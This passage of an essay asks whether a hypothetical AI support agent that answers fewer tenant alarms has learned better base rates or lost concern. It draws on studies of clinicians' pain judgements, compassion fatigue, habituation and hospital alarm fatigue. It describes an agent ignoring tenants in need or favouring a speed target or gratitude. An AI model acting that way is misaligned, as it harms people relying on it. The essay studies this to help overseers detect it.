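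The manager could ask each agent how likely the tenant is to be in trouble. If both answered accurately, A would say 11% and B would say 43%, and the puzzle would be solved. In principle, an agent's reported confidence should depend on evidence and base rates but not on what is at stake. For example, a radiologist should be quicker to report a possible tumour if missing it would be fatal, but should not be more confident that it is there.

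People are not very good at separating how likely something is from how much it matters. In *Priors and payoffs in confidence judgments*, Locke, Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues (2020) had ten observers judge whether a pattern tilted left or right and say whether their confidence was high or low. They varied how often each tilt appeared and how many points each correct answer earned. Only one observer's confidence followed the frequencies and not the points, and even that observer adjusted too little. The others either let the points affect their confidence or adjusted it for neither frequencies nor points. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in experiments with 204 people who judged the lengths of lines. Penalizing one kind of error five times as heavily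 as the other shifted people's reported confidence, although the penalty gave no information about which answer was right. If an agent worked similarly, its stated probability would already include some of its care weight, and B might report well below 43%.

### What if belief and value are mixed together?

These findings suggest a deeper objection, which is that a brain-like agent might not have a belief about the base rate and a separate degree of concern. It might have learned only how good or bad it seems to send someone when this alarm sounds. That quantity might be 1.1 for A and 1.7 for B, with nothing inside either agent corresponding to the numbers we multiplied to get them. An agent could even learn the criterion directly, by becoming stricter after unrewarded visits and more lenient after rewarded ones. Classical signal detection theory treats the criterion as fixed, but *Stimulus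 uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (de la Cuesta-Ferrer, Koß and colleagues, 2025) cites growing evidence that observers keep adjusting it to suit the task.

Neuroscience hasn't settled how separate the two are in people. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) combines uncertainty about signals and uncertainty about payoffs in a single model. It leaves open whether the brain handles them separately or they are one process that two research traditions describe differently.

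There is also some evidence that the effects of belief and lost concern interact. An agent that has both learned the 4% base rate and lost concern, so that w is 0.4, would have a threshold of 24, which is A's 6 multiplied by B's 4. On a logarithmic scale the two effects add, so 56% of the change can be attributed to belief and 44% to lost concern. Locke and colleagues tested whether the effects of frequencies and points add in this way and found that on average they did not, mainly because of four of the ten observers. This is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but it is a reason to treat the percentages as approximate.

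The objection is weaker against the kind of agent Byrnes describes. Prediction errors train its world model and rewards train its critic, so what the agent expects is at least partly separate from what it wants. The separation is incomplete because what the agent wants influences what it attends to, and therefore what its model learns.

The manager can still use counterfactual probes even if the objection is entirely right, because the care weight only describes choices. Animal researchers face a comparable problem when they want to know whether an animal sees a stimulus differently or merely favours one response. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that a single curve of choices in a simple two-choice task cannot answer this, but that two conditions can if the experimenter knows how their biases are related. The same approach works for an agent whatever its internal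 structure. The decline behaved like a change of belief if credible news about the base rate restores the agent's responses, and like a loss of concern if only a larger reward for helping does.

The two results also call for different repairs. One calls for better information, and the other for changes to the agent's rewards or training. Some agents might not respond to either repair until they had received many more alarms. There may be no definite answer to whether such an agent stopped believing its tenants or stopped caring about them, but the manager would still have to retrain it or take it off the job.

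## What happens to people who face suffering every day?

Nurses and doctors have an experience similar to the support agent's year, but for much longer. Psychologists have separately measured several parts of their response, including how much pain they see in a face, how unpleasant they find it to watch, how much help they offer and whether they believe the patient. These don't always change together. A clinician may be less upset than a layperson by the sight of pain and still be just as willing to relieve it.

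### Ten seconds of strong pain

Clinicians tend to rate pain lower than their patients do, and the gap is generally wider among those with more experience. Exposure itself is one suspected cause, since someone who sees severe pain every day may stop counting moderate pain as pain. Comparing junior nurses with senior ones can't isolate this effect, because the two groups also differ in age, knowledge and workload. Researchers have therefore exposed people with no clinical experience to others' pain and measured how their judgements changed.

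Prkachin, Mass and Mercer ran an early experiment of this kind in 2004. Coll (2016), in *La perception de la douleur d’autrui chez les professionnels de la santé*, describes how participants watched expressions of intense pain for 0, 1, 5 or 10 seconds and then decided whether a patient in a new clip was in pain. The longer they had watched, the stricter their criterion for reporting pain.

*Repeated exposure to vicarious pain alters electrocortical processing of pain expressions* (Coll, Grégoire and colleagues, 2016) used the same design while recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). The participants were 40 adults who had never worked in healthcare. Half watched a one-second clip of a patient in intense pain ten times in a row, and the other half watched the same patients with neutral faces. A different patient then appeared for a third of a second, showing either moderate pain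 or no pain, and participants pressed a button to say which. They each did this 200 times and were told to report pain when in doubt.

| | After neutral faces | After intense pain |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate pain recognised | 80% | 73% |
| Neutral faces judged painful | 8% | 6% |
| Sensitivity (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Response bias (higher is stricter) | 0.14 | 0.45 |

The groups differed significantly in bias but not in sensitivity. Converting the average rates into d′, the measure used earlier for the support agent, gives about 2.2 for both groups. People who had just seen intense pain could still tell pain from its absence, but they were less ready to call what they saw pain.

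A lower base rate can't justify this shift, because for both groups, half the test clips showed pain. A lower care weight is also an unlikely cause, because the answers didn't affect any patient. Coll suggests that participants may have used the intense expressions as an anchor for judging the moderate ones. Their visual systems may also have adapted to the shapes that pain makes in a face, although Coll expects this to explain only a small part of the effect. Either process would be honest miscalibration. A nurse who underestimates pain for such a reason needs a better standard of comparison, which could be the patient's own rating.

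It is less clear how much of the underestimation in hospitals comes from this. The experiment measured judgements made seconds after exposure, whereas hospital staff are exposed over careers that last decades. It also didn't test whether angry or frightened faces would have had the same effect.

Repeated exposure can also weaken the brain's response to others' pain without changing how painful people judge it to be. In *Neural Correlates of Empathy with Pain Show Habituation Effects*, Preis, Kröner-Herwig and colleagues (2015) showed 62 students 64 photographs of hands over 128 trials. In half the photographs, a device was pressing painfully on a finger. Over about 45 minutes, the response to the painful photographs fell in several brain regions, including the insula, a fold of the cortex that is active when people feel pain and when they watch others in pain. This is an example of *habituation*,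 a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to sensory or motor fatigue. But the students' ratings of the pain showed no significant decline. A researcher who looked only at the scans might have concluded that the students were losing interest in other people's pain, though they still thought it hurt about as much as before.

### Does medical training lower estimates of pain?

Dirupo, Totaro and colleagues (2021), in *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network*, looked for changes during medical school. They ran several experiments, including pilots, with 375 participants in total. In the first main experiment, 120 people watched short videos of faces in pain and rated the pain. There were 30 lay people, 30 medical students in years one and two, 30 in years three and four, and 30 in years five and six.

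The beginners gave higher ratings than both the most senior students and the lay people, and no other pair of groups differed significantly. Training that dulls the perception of pain would explain the gap between beginners and senior students, but the senior students rated pain about as people with no medical education did. Dirupo and colleagues suggest that new students may be unusually alert to signs of illness and that this alertness fades. If so, a manager who used a trainee's first month as the standard would mistake a return to normal for a loss of concern. The support agent's manager could make the same mistake with the agent's ninety alarms.

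The statistical evidence is modest. Only the difference between beginners and the most senior students would remain significant under a strict correction for testing all six pairs of the four groups.

The second experiment compared 26 senior students with 26 lay people in a brain scanner. The groups' pain ratings again did not differ significantly. But activity in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, another region that responds to one's own and others' pain, rose more steeply with rated pain in the lay people than in the students. The left insula showed a similar difference, but only when the analysis was restricted to regions chosen in advance. Dirupo and colleagues interpret this as reduced sensitivity, in the everyday sense, to others' pain. They advise against treating it as a general loss of empathy, partly because the groups scored similarly on an empathy questionnaire.

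### Less distress and more help

None of these experiments measured how much people helped. In his thesis, Coll set out two conflicting predictions. Clinicians might help less than lay people because they perceive less pain in others, or help more because their own discomfort interferes less. Psychologists call this discomfort *personal distress* and distinguish it from *empathic concern*, which is warmth and compassion for the other person.

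The first experiment compared 22 clinicians (16 nurses and 6 physiotherapists, with 11 years' experience on average) with 22 people who had never worked in healthcare. Everyone played a professional treating pain. They saw a photograph of a patient, then chose how much help to give on a slider that ran from none to the maximum time allowed. More help led to a picture of the patient in less pain, but also to a longer wait, from 1 to 20 seconds. Someone who always gave the maximum would spend about 19 minutes longer on the task than someone who gave little or nothing.

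Clinicians offered patients in pain more help than lay people did, averaging 71 out of 100 against 64. The difference was 0.62 standard deviations, a moderate effect that only just reached significance (p = 0.048). The two groups rated the patients' pain similarly, so a difference in perceived pain doesn't explain why clinicians offered more help. Clinicians also reported less personal distress on a questionnaire, averaging 14.7 against 19.2 for lay people. Across both groups, people who reported more distress tended to offer less help.

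The clinicians' larger offers could reflect either a higher care weight w or a lower cost c in the rule for helping, so they don't necessarily show that the clinicians cared more. Coll favours an explanation that fits a lower c, namely that people who find suffering less distressing mind less about prolonging a task full of it. The clinicians may also have known that treating pain takes time, or been more used to the role. For an agent with something like Sympathy Reward, the important possibility is that a weaker unpleasant reaction could make helping easier.

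The difference in help did not appear again when Coll ran the task in a scanner with 15 new clinicians and 15 new lay people. The clinicians offered 80 and the lay people 78, a difference well within chance (p = 0.57). With groups this small, a study would detect an effect as large as the first one only a little over a third of the time, so the second result doesn't refute the first. The second study also differed from the first. The longest wait was now 15 seconds, the clinicians were younger and less experienced, and participants knew the experimenters were monitoring them, which may have encouraged everyone to be generous. This time, people who reported more empathic concern offered more help, and personal distress had no detectable relationship with help.

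In the scanner, clinicians who saw pain had more activity than lay people in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling emotion. Coll takes this as a sign that they were regulating their reactions. However, activity on the right side of this region was higher in people who reported more personal distress, the opposite of what he had predicted. He suggests that people who are easily distressed have to work harder to control their reactions. That is plausible, but it means high activity could indicate either successful control or a strong reaction that needs controlling.

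Overall, the experiments don't support the idea that clinicians help less, and they weakly support the idea that clinicians help more. The help they measured was a few seconds of waiting on behalf of people in photographs, so we can't infer from this how a tired nurse would treat a real patient at the end of a night shift.

### What suspicion changes

An observer can also discount pain because they doubt it is genuine. After each rating, Dirupo and colleagues showed participants two other ratings, one presented as the patient's own and the other as the average from 20 medical practitioners. Half an hour later, participants unexpectedly had to rate the same faces again. If medical students trust their profession over their patients, their second ratings should have moved mainly towards the practitioners' average.

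Both kinds of feedback influenced people's second ratings, and medical training made no significant difference to how far the ratings moved. Senior students had more positive automatic associations with doctors in a separate test, but these associations didn't predict how they used the feedback.

Distrust seemed to matter more, though the evidence for it was inconsistent. Participants who said at the end of the first experiment that they had doubted the expressions more had given lower pain ratings and moved further towards the doctors' opinion. Neither result appeared in the second experiment. There, the ventral striatum, a brain region that responds to reward, was more active in trusting participants when the patient's rating matched their own, and this effect was weaker in participants with more doubts. Distrust did not significantly change how far people moved towards the patient's rating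 in either experiment.

The doubters' suspicion also had some basis, because the people in the videos were actors simulating pain. It may have reflected a fairly good estimate of p, the probability that the distress was real. Nobody varied how much the participants distrusted the videos, so some other trait could explain both their doubts and their use of the feedback.

De Ruddere, Goubert and colleagues, in *The impact of being primed with social deception upon observer responses*, did vary suspicion indirectly. They asked 55 members of the public to read a text, supposedly for a separate memory study. Some read about how people use the Belgian healthcare system, others about how people abuse it. Everyone then watched 16 videos of four patients with chronic back pain performing movements such as lifting a box. After each video, they rated the patient's pain, their own sympathy and their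 willingness to help.

The text about abuse had no direct effect on any of these ratings. It led people to judge the patients less positively as individuals, and those who judged them less positively saw less pain and felt less sympathy. De Ruddere and colleagues therefore report an indirect effect on pain ratings and sympathy, but not on willingness to help. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect, partly because participants gave their overall judgement of the patients last, so deciding that a patient was in little pain might have led them to like that patient less.

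Explicit warnings have had clearer effects. In earlier studies that De Ruddere and colleagues discuss, observers gave lower estimates of pain after learning that some patients might be faking. In one of these studies, the observers were healthcare professionals. Such a warning is a claim about the base rate of faking, so observers who lower their estimates in response may be recalibrating if the claim is true, or honestly miscalibrated if it is false. A housing association that tells its agent that tenants misuse their pendants could thus reduce visits without reducing the agent's concern.

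### The same injury in hospital and at home

A person may also respond less in one place and as strongly as ever in another. *Differences in empathy toward patients between medical and nonmedical students* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a brain-imaging experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which nurses looked at photographs of injured body parts and imagined that the injury had happened to a friend or relative, sometimes in a hospital and sometimes at home. When the nurses imagined a hospital rather than a home, regions associated with sharing another's pain, including the insula, responded less, while a region that helps people distinguish themselves from others and think about others' minds responded more.

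Nurses who had worked for longer reported less negative feeling about injuries in the hospital scenes, but not about those at home. A general loss of feeling would have affected both. The nurses may have learned to control their reactions at work, or they may have assumed that someone in a hospital was already treating the wound, so their own help would do less good. But the finding doesn't rule out a loss that matters, because concern that a nurse feels only at home doesn't help patients. Similarly, a support agent might respond well to a distressed stranger in a test and poorly to the tenants it hears from every day.

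Kim and colleagues point out that the nurses were imagining people close to them, who may evoke different feelings than patients do. In their own experiment, 19 medical students and 19 other students read short stories about ill patients and unconcerned doctors, taking the point of view of either the patient or the doctor. Both groups reported more concern when they took the patient's view. The groups differed in their use of a brain region involved in understanding other minds. Compared with the other students, the medical students used it less when they took the patient's view than when they took the doctor's. The medical students may have found a doctor's thoughts easier or more interesting to imagine. The scans alone don't show whether they would have treated the patient any worse.

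### Can a brain scan measure concern?

Researchers often treat weaker responses in these regions as signs of weaker empathy. According to a review cited by Dirupo and colleagues, only about 30% of the imaging studies that checked found that people with stronger insula and cingulate responses to others' pain also scored higher on empathy questionnaires. This could mean that the questionnaires measure empathy poorly, or that the scans do.

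EEG has a similar problem. Coll and colleagues measured the late positive potential, an electrical response that begins about 400 milliseconds after a picture appears and is usually larger when the picture is emotionally intense. After repeated exposure to intense pain, participants' responses to painful and neutral faces differed less. The painful faces may have become less striking to them, which is how Coll and colleagues interpret the result. Concluding that the participants cared less about the people in pain would require a further inference.

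Camara, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in the empathic experience of pain*, tested what this response measures. They recorded EEG from 37 people looking at pictures of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations. On average, the late positive potential was larger for the painful pictures, but people with larger responses did not rate the pain as worse or report more empathy. A machine-learning program did no better than chance at telling from a single recording whether someone was looking at a painful picture.

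The response may still carry some information about concern, because people who described themselves as more callous and uncaring had weaker responses. It could help to compare groups, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one nurse has stopped caring. An engineer who finds a fading "distress" signal inside an agent should be equally careful until someone shows that the signal predicts how the agent treats people.

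### Does empathy fall during medical training?

Many papers on medical education start from the worry that students become less empathic as they train, but the evidence conflicts. Kim and colleagues cite some studies that found a decline, some that found no change and some that found an increase. They suggest that researchers have relied too much on questionnaires and have used the word "empathy" for different things.

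These differences of definition can change a study's result. Suppose a student learns to stay calm at the bedside, gets better at working out what patients are worried about, and remains just as willing to stay late for them. A questionnaire about sharing others' feelings would record a decline, one about understanding their point of view would record an improvement, and one about concern would record no change. Dirupo and colleagues also note that the direction of the reported effect depends on which score researchers use. It would be more useful to ask which of these abilities or motives changed, and whether patients received worse care as a result.

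In the largest of these surveys, *Empathy in Clinical Practice*, Gleichgerrcht and Decety (2013) collected answers from 7,584 qualified physicians in more than 20 countries. They found almost no correlation (0.02) between years of practice and empathic concern. After adjusting for age and gender, more and less experienced physicians did not differ significantly in concern, personal distress or taking others' perspectives. This counts against the idea that doctors lose concern with each year of practice, though it doesn't settle what happens in medical school.

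### Is compassion fatigue a loss of compassion?

The survey of physicians also measured compassion fatigue, which it divided into *burnout*, which involves hopelessness and difficulty doing one's job well, and *secondary traumatic stress*, which comes from exposure at work to other people's trauma. The survey separately measured *compassion satisfaction*, the pleasure of doing the job well.

The table gives standardised coefficients for the 1,881 physicians who completed every questionnaire. Each coefficient is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a trait rises by one standard deviation and the other measured traits stay the same.

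| Trait | Compassion satisfaction | Burnout | Secondary traumatic stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal distress | −0.22 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Empathic concern | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Taking others' perspectives | 0.13 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Personal distress predicted secondary traumatic stress much more strongly than empathic concern did, but the two predicted burnout almost equally well. The last two figures for taking others' perspectives were not statistically significant.

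Doctors can be worn out by their work and still care about patients and enjoy helping them. When Gleichgerrcht and Decety compared physicians at the extremes of the scales, those with high compassion fatigue reported more concern than those with low fatigue, which suggests that compassion fatigue is not simply a loss of compassion. Of the 7,584 physicians, 373 had high scores for both fatigue and satisfaction.

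But the physicians were describing themselves, and a doctor who has become indifferent may still believe they are compassionate, or may not want to admit otherwise. The questionnaire also asks about people in general, so it could miss a loss of concern for patients alone. Because each physician answered only once, the survey can't show whether easily distressed doctors become fatigued or fatigue makes doctors more easily distressed.

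Researchers also disagree about whether to define compassion fatigue as a reduced ability to empathise or a reduced willingness to do so. A worker with less ability misreads distress despite trying, while one with less willingness stops trying. This distinction resembles the one between sensitivity and the care weight.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,161 teachers in Zhejiang, China, for *Kindergarten teachers’ compassion fatigue*. They measured ability with a questionnaire about seeing things from others' points of view, and motivation with three questions, including whether the teacher wants to know what a child in a bad mood is thinking. Teachers with higher scores on either measure reported less compassion fatigue. Both scores predicted burnout, but only motivation predicted secondary stress.

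The relationships were weak. Ability and motivation together explained only 3.8% of the variation in compassion fatigue beyond what age, job title and other background details did. The survey can't show that ability or motivation had declined, because each teacher answered only once. Perhaps fatigue makes teachers less curious about children's feelings, or teachers who were never very curious find the job more tiring.

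The results for teachers and physicians differ. Chen and colleagues measured ability with a different-language version of the perspective-taking scale that Gleichgerrcht and Decety used. Scores predicted burnout in the teachers but not in the physicians. Motivated teachers also reported less fatigue, while concerned physicians reported more. Wanting to know what a child is thinking may differ from feeling compassion for a patient, and the two jobs make different demands. So a single "compassion fatigue" score is a poor guide to whether someone has lost ability, motivation or neither.

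### Who stays in the job?

Most of this research compares different people at one time, so it is hard to separate the effects of the work from the effects of who chooses it and who leaves. Suppose 100 nurses start work. Half have a personal distress score of 20 and half a score of 12, so the average is 16. Over ten years, 30 of the more distressed nurses leave, along with 10 of the others. The remaining 60 have an average score of 14.7. Although no nurse's score has changed, a researcher who compared those 60 with new recruits might conclude that nursing had made them calmer.

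Concern could fall in the same way if the nurses who cared most left, or rise if the indifferent ones did. Coll recognises that traits other than clinical experience may explain his results, and recommends following the same people over time. Recruitment can also bias a survey. Gleichgerrcht and Decety recruited physicians through a banner on a medical website. The most exhausted doctors may have been especially likely to ignore it, or especially keen to respond.

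Differences between generations add to the difficulty. Among these physicians, 60% of the women but 44% of the men had less experience than average, and the women reported more empathic concern. A simple comparison of junior and senior doctors would therefore partly compare women with men.

The support agent's manager avoids some of these problems because the log covers a single agent for the whole year. An organisation that runs many agents and retires those with the most complaints would face them. Its agents might seem to become more caring with age, on average, only because it had retired the careless ones.

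## Which patterns of behaviour point one way or the other?

Besides the response rate, a year-long log of one agent shows the manager whose alarms the agent ignored, what it did before ignoring them, and how it behaved after learning that it had been wrong. Recalibration and erosion often lead to different behaviour in these respects, though either pattern can usually have some other cause. The manager can make all these comparisons without interfering in the agent's work.

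### Whose alarms does the agent ignore?

An agent that has learned which alarms to trust should respond less only to those that proved untrustworthy. Vervet monkeys do something similar. Their leopard alarm sends listeners up trees, while their eagle alarm makes them look up or run into bushes. *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates* (Cheney and Seyfarth, 1996) describes repeatedly playing one monkey's recorded leopard alarm to another monkey when no leopard was near. The listener soon stopped responding, but she still reacted to the same caller's eagle alarm as she would to a real eagle sighting.

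The listener's indifference did spread between calls with similar meanings. Female vervets often give a long trill called a wrr when they meet a neighbouring group, and a quite different-sounding call, a chutter, if the meeting turns aggressive. A monkey that had stopped responding to another's wrrs also responded little to that caller's chutters. The vervets had discounted a caller on one subject, whichever call she used, but still responded to her calls about another.

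These results alone don't show that the listener distrusted the caller, since she might instead have lost interest in the neighbours. To find out, one would have to play her a different monkey's chutter. Field studies have found that vervets, marmots and some other animals distinguish reliable callers from unreliable ones, although in some species listeners respond the same way to every caller.

The support agent's equivalent is the man who sets off his pendant alarm in his sleep. The agent should discount his night alarms but still act if he says he has chest pain, and it should treat his neighbour's alarms as before. If it also responds less to the neighbour, whose alarms have nearly all been real, better estimates of reliability don't explain the change.

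A decline across the whole building can still be justified, such as when crises have become rarer everywhere or a warden has left. A narrow decline can also be erosion, because the agent may have stopped caring about one tenant who is rude or whose crying is hard to listen to. The manager should therefore compare tenants with similar records. Suppose Joan and Derek each raised 50 alarms last year, and the wardens later found that five of each were real. The agent answered 35 of Joan's alarms and 15 of Derek's. Their alarms were equally reliable, so something else explains the gap. If Derek swears at the agent, it may have come to treat him as an enemy, but the manager should first check whether visits to him take longer or he has asked for fewer.

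### What if the decline looks like habituation?

Thompson and Spencer listed the standard characteristics of habituation in 1966, and *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams et al., 2008) updated the list, which now has ten. Three are especially useful here. *Stimulus specificity* means that the decline in response does not fully extend to a different stimulus. Sleeping cats that had stopped waking to a 500-hertz tone also slept through a 600-hertz tone, but a 1,000-hertz tone woke them. *Spontaneous recovery* means that the response at least partly returns if the stimulus stops for a while. *Dishabituation* means that a different stimulus restores the response to the original one. The agent would show dishabituation if it had stopped reacting to pendant alarms and then answered the next one because a smoke alarm had just gone off.

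Specificity and dishabituation help to rule out other explanations for a weaker response. For example, a rat that works for water may slow down because it is no longer thirsty. Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014), in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, recommend testing for both characteristics to exclude this. If the rat speeds up again after an unrelated stimulus, its slowing was probably not due to reduced thirst, since the stimulus should not make it thirsty again. Similarly, if an agent that had stopped reacting to a sound reacts to it again after a smoke alarm goes off, a worn microphone is probably not the cause, since the alarm would not repair it.

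But the criteria describe how a response declines and recovers, and an important stimulus can produce the same course as a trivial one. The agent could habituate to the pendant along the same curve whether one alarm in five is real or one in a hundred. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) describes habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli. That is probably what makes it useful, but repetition is a poor guide to relevance when the repeated stimulus is someone calling for help. According to Lloyd and colleagues' list, weaker stimuli also produce a faster or larger decline, and very intense ones may produce none, so an agent that habituated in this way would stop responding to quiet tenants first, whatever they needed.

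Recovery and dishabituation count somewhat against the agent having learned a better estimate. If it has learned over a year that only 4% of disturbances are crises, a fortnight without alarms gives it little reason to trust the pendants more, and a smoke alarm in another building gives it no reason. An agent whose response rebounds after either is probably not acting on a considered belief about the pendants' reliability, though the rebound doesn't show lost concern either.

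The agent could also lose concern through habituation. Lloyd and colleagues argue that rewards themselves become less effective with repetition, and that weak ones, such as a light coming on, do so fastest. They think most of the rewards that govern daily behaviour are weak, including smiles and praise. If a tenant's relief works as a reward for the agent and weakens each time, the agent is getting used to its reason for helping. The manager would see the same specificity, recovery and dishabituation as in an agent that had got used to a meaningless noise.

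### Is it repetition or overwork?

Hospitals use the terms *alarm fatigue* and *alert fatigue* for staff responding less after too many alarms or computer warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguished two explanations. Clinicians may be overloaded with work and uninformative alerts. Or they may become desensitised to any alert they keep seeing, in which case they should accept a new alert less often after its first months.

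Ancker and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received more than 1.2 million reminders, for instance to give a vaccine or order a test. The median clinician accepted 19% of their own reminders.

| What differed | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| One more reminder per patient visit | 30% lower |
| Share of repeats for the same patient in the same year 5 percentage points higher | 10% lower |
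| More patient visits in the year | No detectable difference |
| A new reminder had been in use for longer | An early peak and then a fall for only one of six reminders |

The exception was a flu vaccine reminder, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. So the number of reminders and the share of repeats predicted the low acceptance rates, while the amount of work and growing familiarity with an alert did not explain them. Another study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find a decline with familiarity. Clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

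Ignoring a repeated reminder may be sensible, because it often tells the clinician nothing new. But Ancker and colleagues could not check which of the ignored reminders mattered. They also compared clinicians with one another, so the repeats might be a result of ignoring reminders rather than a cause, since an ignored reminder may come up again. The support agent's log is ambiguous in the same way, because tenants who get no answer may repeat their requests.

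Two studies from one children's hospital illustrate how easily workload can be mistaken for fatigue. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these alarms a patient had triggered in the past two hours, the longer nurses outside the room took to respond to that patient's next potentially critical alarm. The table gives the modelled response times in minutes.

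| Alarms in the past two hours that needed no action | Intensive care | Ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 5.3 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 8.5 | 15.6 |

The sample was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse busy with another child will be slow whatever she thinks of alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) describes a larger, later study by the hospital's researchers, which covered 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit. Only 50 of its 11,745 alarms needed action. When the researchers considered many factors together, recent exposure to needless alarms had no effect on response time. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two took 10.6 minutes. Nurses also took longer when a child's family was in the room, perhaps because they expected a parent to fetch them if something was wrong. The second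 study did not include intensive care, so alarm fatigue may still explain some of the delay there.

It also found that nurses in their first year responded in 4.4 minutes and more experienced nurses in 8.8. The experienced nurses may have learned which alarms they could ignore, or they may have come to care less. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's own summary, *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, supports the first explanation, reporting that nurses responded to alarms that needed action in under a minute on average. However, that average is based on at most 50 alarms and does not separate new nurses from experienced ones.

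To check whether a shortage of wardens explains the support agent's decline, the manager can compare recent quiet nights with quiet nights in the agent's first month. If the shortage is the cause, the agent should respond as it did then whenever both wardens are free. Doing somewhat better on quiet nights than on busy ones is not enough, because an agent that cares less will also help more when helping is easier.

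Tracking only the typical wait can miss a difference in the longest waits. In the first hospital study, ward nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes in the group with the most needless alarms, and within 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest. But a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 57.6 minutes in the first group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the second.

### Does graver distress still get more help?

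In the second hospital study, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. A similar gap in the agent's log would not rule out lost concern, because an agent whose concern is eroding can still respond faster to the most serious alarms than to others.

Suppose the agent thinks an alarm is 43% likely to be real, and a visit deducts 2 points. If the alarm is real, a visit is worth 5 points for a minor problem, 10 for a serious one and 100 for a grave one. The agent multiplies the probability, the benefit and its care weight, and sends someone if the result is more than 2. With a care weight of 1, it gets 2.2, 4.3 and 43, so it sends someone in all three cases. With a care weight of 0.4, it gets 0.9, 1.7 and 17, so it sends someone only for the grave problem. It still ranks the three correctly and helps in the worst case, but it no longer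 helps tenants whose problems are real but not life-threatening.

An agent that has recalibrated after learning should show a different pattern, responding less to signals that have proved unreliable, however grave they seem, and as readily as before to the rest. If the fall detectors are faulty, it might reasonably discount an apparent broken hip and still help a tenant who rings to say she can't open her medicine. If it stops responding to moderate needs even though the signals for them are as reliable as before, the manager has better grounds for suspecting erosion. A staff shortage would have the same effect, because it makes every visit harder to staff, so the manager also needs to check the rota.

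An agent that finds distress unpleasant might help least when a tenant is most distressed, because those are the calls it most wants to avoid. It might spend twenty minutes helping one tenant look for her glasses but only four with another who is sobbing. A short call can still be good care if the agent used it to get a warden to visit her, so the manager has to check what happened after the call.

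The manager shouldn't rely on the agent's own ratings of how serious calls are. An agent that has come to believe its tenants exaggerate will record serious calls as minor, so its responses will seem to match the need. Ambulance and hospital records are a better standard. They matter because an agent that responds less may do so in serious cases too. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that frequent false alerts led staff to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse.

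### Does the agent check before staying silent?

Tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give false predator alarms when competing for food, and the caller can take what the others leave behind when they run. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2013), in *Proximate factors underpinning receiver responses to deceptive false alarm calls*, report that capuchins flee from alarms less often during such competition than at other times, but look around for a predator about as often. Looking takes little energy and doesn't require leaving the food. When the researchers played false and genuine alarms away from any food contest, the monkeys reacted to both at the same rate, so the situation probably matters more than the sound. It is still unclear whether capuchins distrust the alarm during a contest or pay less attention to every signal.

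The support agent can likewise stop making visits and keep making phone calls. In the earlier example, a visit had a benefit of 100 and a cost of 10, and a call cost 2. An agent with a care weight of 1 should call whenever it puts the chance of an emergency above about 2.2%, while one with a care weight of 0.4 will call only above 6.7%. If the agent put the chance at 5% and dismissed the alarm without calling, that points towards lost concern, provided the figures are roughly right and the agent was free to call.

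The reverse inference is weaker. Frequent calls don't prove that an agent's concern is intact, because the agent that cares less will also ring if it believes the chance of an emergency is 20%. And an agent that cares fully should stop ringing about a pendant whose alarms are almost always false.

The manager can use this pattern only if the log shows whether the agent investigated an alarm or merely closed it. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, made a similar distinction. It counted a response as effective if the nurse checked the alarm, interpreted the signs, and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. It counted silencing the alarm without investigating as ineffective. Nurses responded effectively to 39% of alarms before they received the manual and to 47% afterwards. A count of silenced alarms would not have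 shown whether the nurses had looked at the patient.

### Where does the saved effort go?

Suppose the agent now sends wardens on 100 fewer half-hour visits a month. The manager can check the rota to see how the wardens spent those 50 hours. If most of the time went to longer visits with tenants in confirmed trouble, the agent was probably redirecting help to greater needs. If the wardens spent it waiting while the agent closed calls quickly to meet its speed target, the agent may have come to care less about the tenants than about the target.

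The change can be justified even if the savings don't go back to the tenants, because the association itself may have decided to spend the money on a new boiler. Extra help for some tenants isn't enough to show that the change is justified, since an agent that works for approval might give the spare hours to whoever thanks it most warmly. The manager should compare the extra visits with evidence of need that doesn't depend on gratitude, such as recent falls or hospital discharges.

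### Does it go back to the people it passed over?

As with Rosa, the agent should follow up with a tenant whose alarm it ignored, and it can send a message without needing a warden. If it thought the alarm was false, the tenant's reply will also help it judge the next one. If an agent followed up on seven in ten ignored alarms in spring but only one in ten by autumn, a shortage of wardens doesn't explain the drop.

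The agent might still have a good explanation. The tenant may have asked not to hear from it, or an engineer may have confirmed that her pendant was broken. An honestly miscalibrated agent may also be so sure nothing was wrong that it sees no reason to ask.

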